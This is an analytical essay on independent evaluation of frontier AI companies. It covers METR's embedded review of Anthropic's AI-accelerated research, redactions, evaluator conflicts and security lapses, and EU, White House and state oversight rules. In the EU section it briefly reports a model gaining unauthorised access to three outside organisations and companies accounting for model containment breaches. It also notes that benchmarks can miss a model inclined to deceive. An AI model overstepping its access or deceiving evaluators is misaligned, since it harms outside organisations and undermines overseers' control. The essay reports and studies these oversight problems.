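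The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. The released model was different from the one announced in December, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and the set of problems had changed, so the lower score does not show that OpenAI cheated. An outsider who fully trusted the arrangement would have readily accepted these explanations, but after January many people had reason to look for a more damaging one.

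Epoch AI could have avoided much of the damage without giving up OpenAI's money. If the November paper had named OpenAI as the benchmark's funder and owner, readers would have discounted the o3 score a little and waited for a test on the 50 held-back problems. Epoch AI instead disclosed the tie only after OpenAI had used the benchmark to promote a model, which gave people reason to wonder what else they had not heard. The terms mattered more than the funding, because a contract that forbids disclosure prevents even an honest evaluator from warning its readers.

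METR's position is better in this respect. It disclosed its staff's friendships and shared offices, and it reports its free use of models. This candour has a real drawback, because Gyges quotes METR's own words as the first evidence against it. But a critic who has to rely on an evaluator's disclosures has not shown that the evaluator hid anything.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

On September 18, six days after Amodei's pledge, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluation. In it, the forum welcomes the companies' interest in embedding outsiders and sets five minimum conditions for a credible arrangement. The table matches each condition to the objection it answers best.

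| Condition | Objection it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators control their own text and disclose conflicts. No frontier company owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or makes payment depend on findings | Gyges on ties and money | Friendships, shared offices and free use of models |
| Companies admit several organisations with different expertise and let them publish disagreements | White House complaints about a small circle, and Gyges on staff numbers | Evaluators may all come from the same circle |
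| Evaluators disclose methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak directly to the board, and redactions are narrow and expire | Cotra on hidden judgment, and Brookings on evidence | Companies can still remove trade secrets |
| Companies do not retaliate over unwelcome findings, and evaluators have secure funding | Gyges on revocable access | A company can end the work and give another reason |
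| Evaluators have the access of highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff | Chiodo on documents without people | Closer contact makes cultural capture more likely |

The first condition would rule out some recent practice. According to METR's summary of its Mythos 5.1 tests, published eleven days before the pledge, METR wrote the first draft and Anthropic could then "review and edit the text". METR approved the final version, so it presumably agreed with every sentence, but it did not have full editorial control, and readers can't tell which sentences Anthropic wrote.

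Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced on October 15 that METR's access had begun, also names the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. Accenture had announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude, which looks like the "other significant commercial business" that the letter warns against. Accenture is large enough to depend less on Anthropic than a small charity would, and it has few links to effective altruism. But critics who reject METR because of its staff's friendships also have reason to question Accenture's sales partnership.

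The second condition works only if the evaluators' biases are independent. The reader in the earlier example sees a 20% chance that an evaluator passes everything. If a second evaluator with the same chance of bias also passes the claim, and their biases are unrelated, the reader's confidence should rise from 86% to 94%. If both evaluators come from the same circle, so that they are either both biased or both sound, it should rise only to 90%. These figures assume that the two tests make independent mistakes, which is optimistic if both rely on the same methods. The charity, biosecurity group and consulting firm that Anthropic chose are more varied than three organisations like METR would have been, but each will probably look at different risks and so may not check the others' conclusions.

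None of the conditions gives evaluators the legal powers of a bank supervisor. The letter calls for such terms to be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced" and treats embedded evaluation as a complement to other oversight. It cites AEF-1, the Forum's written standard for the terms of an evaluation, as an example and says the standard has early adopters. It also links to work by Transluce, METR and SecureBio as examples. METR's is the *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, over which the companies had no editorial control. Less than four months later, METR accepted looser terms for Mythos 5.1. An evaluator's support for a standard doesn't guarantee that all its work meets that standard, so readers need to check which terms applied to each report.

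The letter's signatories include the leaders of several evaluation organisations, such as Transluce's Jacob Steinhardt, and a member of METR's policy staff. These evaluators would benefit from secure funding and better access, but they would also have to accept limits on their own business. Other signatories, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, have less to gain.

### Why companies need to trust evaluators

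The Forum's fifth condition would give outsiders some of the industry's most valuable secrets, so a company has to ask whether those outsiders can protect them. METR's record in 2026 is a reason for caution. On August 31, it disclosed two security incidents, which it called near-misses (METR, 2026). The Hacker News' *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026) gives further details.

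In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server with a login page. A fault in the software, which AI had largely written, silently disabled the login and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server, asked one of the agents for its API key (the password that lets software use a company's models), and used the key for three weeks. The usage would have cost about $600,000, but the model provider, which METR didn't name, was supplying it free.

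METR did not notice the theft because its own experiments use so much computing and it had set no spending limit. The theft averaged about $29,000 a day, less than half the daily value of METR's model use at OpenAI in August. The key worked only for public models, and the researcher had no access to sensitive material.

The May incident was less costly but more worrying for a company considering sharing secrets. Attackers, apparently seeking access to frontier models, used AI agents to probe METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing passwords. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a database query tool with a bug that could have revealed unpublished evaluation data. The database was meant to hold nothing sensitive but mistakenly contained data on sensitive models. An independent security researcher alerted METR to the problem. The attackers had tried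 the tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug.

METR told the AI companies it works with before it told the public, added spending alerts and tightened its rules on where staff may keep its passwords and data. That was a responsible reaction, and companies' own security is far from perfect. Still, luck seems to have prevented a leak in May. A company that wanted to limit evaluators' access for other reasons could now cite this case, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether security was its real reason.

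Evaluators have secrets to protect as well. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a test loses its value if the developer sees the questions, as many people feared had happened with FrontierMath. Embedding evaluators helps protect the company's secrets, because sensitive data can stay on the company's own computers instead of reaching a server like the one METR left open. But an evaluator who works on Anthropic's computers has fewer ways to hide test questions and draft findings from Anthropic. Evaluators could keep their most important questions on separate machines and run them only once, but this would slow their work and give others less chance to repeat the test.

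## METR's work inside Anthropic, August to November 2026

Critics were arguing about METR's independence before outsiders could judge what deeper access would produce. The first results came on November 5, 2026, when METR published two documents about its work inside Anthropic. One estimates how much faster the company's models are improving and how much of the speedup is due to AI. The other reviews what Anthropic told the public about this in August. Nearly all the evidence comes from METR and Anthropic, and the recorded reactions come mostly from specialists.

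### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic had promised in September to embed evaluators, and on October 15 it announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic said it wanted to account publicly for its decisions but could not publish everything behind them, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as training details, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see that material and publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, while Anthropic kept the power to require redactions.

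METR had published its own approach to risk assessment a day earlier. Under that approach, METR can disclose whether a company has redacted anything and whether any finding depends significantly on the missing material. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR also kept sole control of its methods and conclusions. METR's summary of the terms for its November documents mentions a right to redact but no veto over publication. Anthropic had held such a veto over METR's earlier reviews that year.

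A company's veto over an evaluator's text may matter little if the evaluator has not seen much confidential information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the older terms, which let Anthropic block or cut any of their text, but it redacted nothing. The three METR researchers had relied entirely on the internal version of the risk report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR's better-informed team had found most useful. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a company's openness, because there is nothing to redact if the company shared no secrets with the evaluator.

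Anthropic's right to redact also looks broader than the one in Amodei's pledge. METR describes a right to redact "any non-public information", while the pledge covered proprietary, legally privileged and security-sensitive material. Anthropic's stated reason for its redactions would fit the pledge's narrower wording, but METR could only report that material was missing and could not insist on publishing it.

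### Eleven weeks of records and interviews

METR's assessment ran from August 12 to October 29. It began a month before Amodei's pledge, and only its last two weeks came after the October announcement. It therefore tested deep access to information, but not everything Anthropic has promised embedded evaluators.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team's effort at about two and a half full-time people. Over eleven weeks, that is nearly 140 working days, compared with 18 for the three investigators who spent six days at OpenAI. The team held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR's list of what it received, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also includes measurements from model training,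 Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

Accounts differ on METR's access to unreleased models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, writes that METR lacked "unrestricted access" to them, which could mean that it had some. Brinsa reports more specifically that METR neither asked to try the models nor received permission to. METR's list fits Brinsa's account, since it includes benchmark scores for internal models but not use of the models.

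Charnock and colleagues proposed levels of access for external evaluators. METR had more than twice their minimum time and an unusual amount of information, but it could not use the unreleased models, so its access to those models would not have reached even the lowest level. The lack of model access did little harm here, because nobody can find out how fast a company's research is moving by prompting one of its models. It would matter far more for checking a claim that an unreleased model does not deceive its users.

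METR learned things from company records that no outside test could have shown, including the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees. Someone who follows only public releases learns of a model when customers get it, perhaps long after it has started helping to build its successor, and never learns of some models at all.

Anthropic could turn down individual requests, although Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected. Outsiders know from METR's disclosure that Anthropic dropped a planned check midway through the work. The check would have examined how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached any conclusion by then, so the decision is not evidence that Anthropic was hiding a bad result. But the check would have helped outsiders judge how much the company spends on safety, which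 they cannot otherwise verify.

METR disclosed two other things that bear on its independence. It took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data. One team member had been in talks with Anthropic about a job and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. The review is a sensible safeguard, though a reviewer is more likely to catch a biased analysis than to notice that a question was never asked.

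### About twice as fast

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade, such as making a program pass a set of tests. The team would not have been surprised if the true rate were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

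The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how quickly the scores rose before and after October 2025. In its main analysis, they rose 1.9 times as fast after that date.

| Analysis | Later rate divided by earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 |
| Main analysis, 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
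| Other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment, using all its evidence | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or how to space the tasks by difficulty. That spacing matters because benchmark scores have no natural unit. If the hardest tasks are only slightly harder than the ones below them, a model that starts to solve them has improved less than it seems to from the raw results. Different assumptions about difficulty produced estimates from 1.1, which means almost no change, to 2.9, which means progress has nearly tripled. METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

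According to Bot Mutiny's account, the lower figure for all developers' models has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would exaggerate the later improvement. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make an ordinary recovery look like acceleration.

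Data on unreleased models strengthened the case for a lasting acceleration. With public models alone, Mowshowitz writes, a sceptic could still argue that Anthropic made a single large jump with its Mythos models and then continued at the old rate. The scores of newer internal models make that argument hard to maintain. They also raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in one of Anthropic's recent system cards, to about 1.9. That increase is modest, but the evidence against a single jump is more important because a faster trend would be much more worrying.

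METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

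Staff also estimated, in informal emoji polls on the company's chat system, how much the best internal model sped up their own work. The average answer was a factor of about 12. METR treated this as very loose evidence, consistent with its criticism of Anthropic's staff survey in May. Even an accurate answer would not measure how much faster research moved overall, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait weeks for a training run.

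METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though staff described "signs of life".

### Two versions of the August risk report

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report had addressed the same subject, acknowledging a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". As Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarised it, the company did not believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

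METR also read a private version, which was less definite and gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private report's figures that the speed-up behind one leading indicator was 1.97. METR thought it would have been more informative to describe this as about two than as below two.

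The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating the research, not to more computing power or other inputs.

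| Statement | Made by | Position on the factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Public risk report, August | Anthropic | "not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Private risk report, August | Anthropic | Slightly below 2, but plausibly above |
| Calculation from the private report | METR | 1.97 on one indicator |
| Share-sale filing, early November | Anthropic | "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| Review of the August report, November 5 | METR | Plausible that the July models had already crossed the warning threshold |

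The public statement was defensible as Anthropic's best guess, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it did not show how close the call was. If the true figure had a 95% chance of lying between about 1.4 and 2.7, with 1.97 near the middle, it would have about a 46% chance of exceeding 2. Anthropic suspected that its estimate was too high, which would lower that probability, but readers who took "not yet" as a firm answer would still have been much too confident.

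METR's estimate of 2 compares Anthropic's current progress with its earlier progress, whereas Anthropic's public August statement compared research with AI to research without it. If AI caused 80% of an increase from 1 to 2, progress without AI would have been 1.2, and AI would have multiplied it by about 1.7. This calculation assumes that the effects of different causes add together and that AI contributed nothing in the earlier period, but it shows that a reader could accept METR's central estimates and still consider Anthropic's statement true. The policy's threshold is easier to meet on those numbers, because it requires only that AI be a plausible cause of a doubling.

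METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. These judgments are compatible because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger is high. Anthropic could therefore have reported a possible crossing without withdrawing its claim that the risk was low.

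This is the strongest case so far of access giving people a better basis for trust. Outsiders could check the logic of the August report, but only someone with the private version could discover that Anthropic had been less certain than it sounded. Readers now have a reason to put less weight on the company's precise public wording. They also have some reason to trust the process, because Anthropic gave METR the private version and let it describe the difference.

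Readers had to wait almost three months for the correction. Anthropic continued to develop models during that time and may have passed the threshold, which had earlier been a close call. Such a delay is less of a problem for an annual bank audit than for a review of research whose pace has doubled.

### The evidence that readers cannot see

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions. METR could describe some of the missing material in general terms and published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The redactions affect its main findings differently.

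| Finding | What readers can examine | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|
| Progress has roughly doubled | METR's analysis of the benchmark index | Estimates of progress in algorithms and other important measures |
| AI caused most of the current acceleration | Summaries of staff opinion and informal polls | METR's main reasons for the judgment |
| Nothing obvious will prevent further acceleration over the next year | METR's conclusion | Details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts |

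The redactions affect the headline figure least. Without any of the redacted evidence, readers would still have benchmark estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, which overlap almost completely with the range METR would not have found surprising. The redactions weaken the two findings about causes and the future more, and those findings matter more for safety. If AI is causing the acceleration and nothing limits it, better models will help build still better ones, perhaps faster than companies can test them. If a shortage of computing power for experiments is about to slow research, companies will have more time for testing.

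METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain. Redacting ambiguous evidence requires more trust from readers than redacting a simple fact. If METR had redacted a password found in an exposed file, readers would only have to trust that the file existed. With ambiguous evidence, they must also trust that METR chose the best interpretation, and no other expert can propose a different one. METR acknowledged that readers therefore had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

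Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, responded on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa reports that McCandlish admitted the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

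The argument is reasonable for a company that has called for the whole industry to slow down. Publishing a working method for faster research would help every competitor, including less careful ones. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers cannot tell which motive decided close cases. McCandlish's agreement with METR counts for less than a second evaluator's would, because his company supplied the evidence and made the redactions.

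METR published its unwelcome conclusion about the threshold and marked where important evidence was missing, so readers can adjust for the redactions. In the earlier calculation about belief, failures were suppressed, and readers mistook a hidden bad result for a good one. Readers of METR's work still cannot check its reasoning for honest mistakes, and a mistake is a real possibility, since most but not all of the team agreed on the main estimate.

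METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It criticised them anyway, but readers cannot know whether an evaluator with a legal right to return would have criticised them more strongly.

An outsider could check METR's work without revealing Anthropic's methods by reading the full report in confidence. Mowshowitz suggested that Congress do so and supported a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper to subpoena Anthropic. A second team of evaluators could examine the hidden evidence and publish only whether it agreed with METR. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. She had an interest in the matter because Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator, but the November redactions support her point about repeatability.

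### Reactions to the report

The assessment changed some specialists' minds. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report, called the assessment the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. She thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, while her colleagues had said only that a crossing by July was plausible.

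Cotra also used METR's estimate to work out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. In her model, a company's progress comes partly from training compute and partly from better methods, which get more out of each unit of compute. If compute grows no faster than before, the whole speedup has to come from better methods. If compute and methods each accounted for half of earlier progress, methods would have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

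Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute are equally important, so that the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Discovering better methods two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to about ten times because improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easiest ideas.

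Cotra's result is close to the 12 in Anthropic's staff polls, but the match supports it less than it appears to, because the polls were informal, the square root is an assumption, and the doubling she starts from rests partly on redacted evidence. In the subtitle of her September essay, she had warned that "We can’t develop safety standards if we have to rely on opaque judgment". By November, she was relying on her colleagues' opaque judgment herself, though she told readers so and said which reasons were missing. Most readers know much less than she does about how far to trust the METR team's judgment.

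Mowshowitz was less surprised and wondered why others were. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research, and he already believed them. By contrast, Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz reports that many people shortened their forecasts after reading METR.

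Some people who had discounted the companies' statements accepted METR's, and this is some of the best evidence that an outside evaluation can change belief. The evidence is limited because METR supplied new data as well as its reputation, and nobody knows which persuaded them. METR was also giving a warning, and people may be readier to believe an evaluator who says that danger is closer than one who says that a company has it under control. The case for outside evaluation usually depends on such reassurances.

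Few members of the public will have read METR's tables, and those who relied on news reports could form quite different beliefs about the same evaluation depending on which article they saw. AP (2026) opened its report by saying that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", according to "an independent monitoring group". That opening omitted that the finding was limited to well-specified tasks, and it treated METR as independent, which METR's critics dispute. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) was more careful. Its headline referred to benchmark progress, and the line below said that METR had no decisive evidence that AI was the cause.

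## What governments, insurers and investors do with outside findings

The decisions of regulators and insurers are a better test of trust than essays or posts. A regulator that lets a model stay on sale, or an insurer that covers the company behind it, could lose a great deal if METR turns out to be wrong, while a specialist who revises a forecast after reading METR's work would lose little.

Governments in Europe and the United States have begun to ask AI companies for outside evaluation, but so far there is no well-documented public case of a regulator, insurer, investor or large customer changing a decision about a frontier AI company because of what an independent evaluator found. Most of the evidence comes from legal texts, official notices and news reports, which contain more information about the rules than about how people use them.

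### What the EU's code asks for

Under the EU's AI Act, companies must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable general-purpose models, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that a company following the code complies with the Act. This reduces the company's paperwork and legal uncertainty.

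The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to have independent outsiders evaluate a model for systemic risks before it goes on the market, in addition to running their own tests. The company must give these evaluators "adequate" access, information, time and other resources. Depending on what is "appropriate", this can include access to the model's internal activations, its chain of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards.

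The code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. It does not specify which of these a given model requires. Charnock and colleagues proposed their three access levels partly to fill this gap, but these have no legal force. A company could argue that black-box access was enough for a new model, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, could disagree without either side clearly misreading the text.

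The code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods. METR had half that time to test Claude Mythos 5.1. A shorter test is not automatically a breach, because the 20 days are not a minimum, but the company would have to explain it.

The code also protects evaluators who study a model after its release. The company must give them free access, may not retaliate over their findings, and normally may not delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. OpenAI's published contract terms are much more restrictive, requiring testers to get its written approval before they publish. The code's rules on testing before release set no limit on publication delays, although findings at that stage could still stop a launch.

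Signatories must also send the AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on sale. The report must explain how the company decided to proceed and whether and how outside evaluators' input affected that decision. It must also describe the evaluators' access and include any available reports from them, within the limits of confidentiality agreements. The company can redact its report only where national security law requires it. The public may get only a summary without sensitive commercial details.

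The AI Office can compare what an evaluator found with what the company did next, which almost nobody else can do. But companies do not submit the report to get permission for a release. A company acting in good faith may even deliver the full report up to 15 business days after release, if it first sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding.

### When a company may do without an evaluator

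A signatory can skip outside evaluation of a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference can be a model on the market before the code came out in July 2025, or a later one that has been through the full risk assessment. The company must know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks and have no known features that would materially increase the risk.

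A new flagship model will rarely qualify for the exemption, since companies usually release one because it is more capable. The exemption better suits smaller, cheaper models. It still depends heavily on benchmarks, which could miss a model that is no more capable than its predecessor but more inclined to deceive. The company would have to consider such differences too, but only if it knew about them.

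The other exemption covers a company that looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. It must start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. If nobody suitable is available, it can go ahead without them after allowing for the extra uncertainty in its own risk assessment. This is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but the shortage can weaken the rule just when many companies are releasing models. A company that uses either exemption has to justify it in its report to the AI Office.

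The code lists three qualifications for evaluators: relevant expertise, good information security, and agreement to protect any confidential information they need. None deals with money or personal ties. In July 2026, the AI Office discussed a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence with experts from 19 organisations. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should be free from the company's "managerial, financial or operational influence". The Commission describes this as its current view, which may change.

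Even with a scoring system, the company would choose among the evaluators who qualified. Under the Act, the European Commission can also evaluate a model itself. Its *Call for participants* (2026) for the July workshop mentions that the Commission may appoint independent experts for such evaluations. This would be closer to the reformed audits in Gujarat, where the plants had no say in who inspected them.

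### What the AI Office has done since August

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, according to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026). The Commission can also restrict access to a model and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). METR lacks these powers. However, the AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

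The EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By mid-October, it had also questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, said at a summit in Dublin that the requests covered issues such as "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used" (first reported by Euronews and quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). The AI Office had judged the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. Some legal experts doubt that the AI Act applies to these incidents at all.

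A panel of independent scientists contributed questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to account for every containment breach by a model, say whether the EU was affected, and explain how they had changed their safety practices. The regulator could ask about much that METR, as an invited investigator, had agreed with OpenAI in August not to examine, including whether the attack was part of a wider pattern and how good OpenAI's planned repairs were.

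METR had published its findings seven weeks before Euronews reported Virkkunen's remarks, so officials had time to read them and may well have used them to write better questions. However, the Commission's account of the requests doesn't mention METR. Virkkunen's reference to external evaluation suggests that the AI Office wants to know whether companies use outside evaluators properly, which is a question about compliance, but it doesn't show that any evaluator's finding led the AI Office to act.

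*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on December 6 that formal investigations could open as early as that month. If the Commission opens one, its published reasons might show whether it gave weight to METR's evidence, the companies' own accounts or neither.

So far, outside evaluators have influenced the rules more visibly than they have influenced individual cases. The AI Office plans a workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* cites the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter and Apollo Research's principles as examples of useful proposals. The agenda includes how long evaluators should stay, what they may publish, and whether reports should indicate if redacted material affects their conclusions. The evaluators know the practical problems better than most, but they would gain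 work from rules that favoured embedding.

Hungary has gone further and proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies. Martino Lena thinks access is necessary but not sufficient, because companies still decide for themselves what "safe" means and when they have tested enough. She wants a public classification of these choices so that the AI Office can see them and compare companies. This would help officials who receive a favourable evaluation work out what the evaluator had agreed to count as a pass.

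### The White House Accord

The American government has so far preferred persuasion. On September 29, 2026, it issued an executive order and launched the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, its name for advanced AI. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord.

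The Accord contained four commitments but no dates. On December 3, the companies and the government's AI task force added deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
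| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

All of this is voluntary. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's description of the Accord as "nonbinding". Each company hires its own auditor, and no deadline applies to the audit itself. The five commitments don't include publishing the auditor's findings. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and outsiders might learn only the auditor's name.

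The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because the companies must hire an auditor a month before they need any standards for the auditor to check. This could work well if the auditor helps expose gaps in the draft, but the auditor could also end up checking compliance with standards that the company wrote with the audit in mind. Because the standards are internal, six companies could adopt six different sets, and a pass at one company would mean something different from a pass at another.

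Anthropic and OpenAI already work with several outside evaluators and may be able to name one of them as auditor, in which case the deadline would change little for either company. It could matter more at a company with less experience of outside scrutiny, especially if customers or officials start asking who its auditor is.

### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

A dispute from 2025 shows how hard it can be to hold a company to a voluntary promise. Google and other developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to tell the public how they carried them out, with exceptions for sensitive information, and to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders took part in assessing the risks of their models.

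Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, without a model card, Google's equivalent of a system card. It published a six-page card 22 days later, on April 16, and a fuller account on April 28 that referred to outside testers without naming them.

On August 29, the campaign group PauseAI released an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments. Google denied this and told Time magazine that the testers had included Apollo Research, the security firms Dreadnode and Vaultis, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Outsiders had waited five months after the model's March release to learn who had tested it. The institute had received the model only after that release, so it could not have influenced the decision to release it.

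Google argued that the March version was experimental and said it would publish a model card when the model was ready for full release. The parliamentarians replied that calling the model experimental did not remove Google's obligations when anybody could use it. Their argument is stronger, because a dangerous ability does the same harm in an experimental version, and Google had opened the model to its free users within days.

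It is harder to show that Google violated the commitments as written. They set no deadline for publication and did not require companies to let a government test every model before release. A company could publish late, describe its testers vaguely and still claim to have explained how outsiders were involved.

The parliamentarians were reacting to missing information rather than to an evaluator's finding. The public pressure from their letter prompted Google to say more but led to no known penalty. Naming the testers did not tell readers what each had examined or found.

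### What California and New York make companies disclose

Some American states have turned part of this promise into law. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. When they deploy a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and how much third-party evaluators were involved.

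New York's RAISE Act imposes a similar duty and is due to take effect in January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to bring it closer to California's law. Neither law requires a company to hire an evaluator or to publish an evaluator's reports, and a company that used no evaluators can comply by saying so.

Under SB 53, Google would have had to describe outside involvement in testing Gemini 2.5 Pro by the time it deployed the model, rather than weeks or months later. A company could again argue that an experimental version is exempt, because the law does not count sharing a model primarily to develop or evaluate it as deployment. That would be a weak argument for a release to millions of ordinary users.

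California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. They scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including pausing development. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company's practice could be better or worse than its score.

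A law that punishes companies for violating their frameworks may discourage precise promises, because a vague framework is harder to violate. Vagueness also makes violations harder for an evaluator to show. If a company commits only to consider a pause, an evaluator can report that the danger has grown but can't easily show that the company has broken its commitment. The maximum fine for one violation is also small, at 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold.

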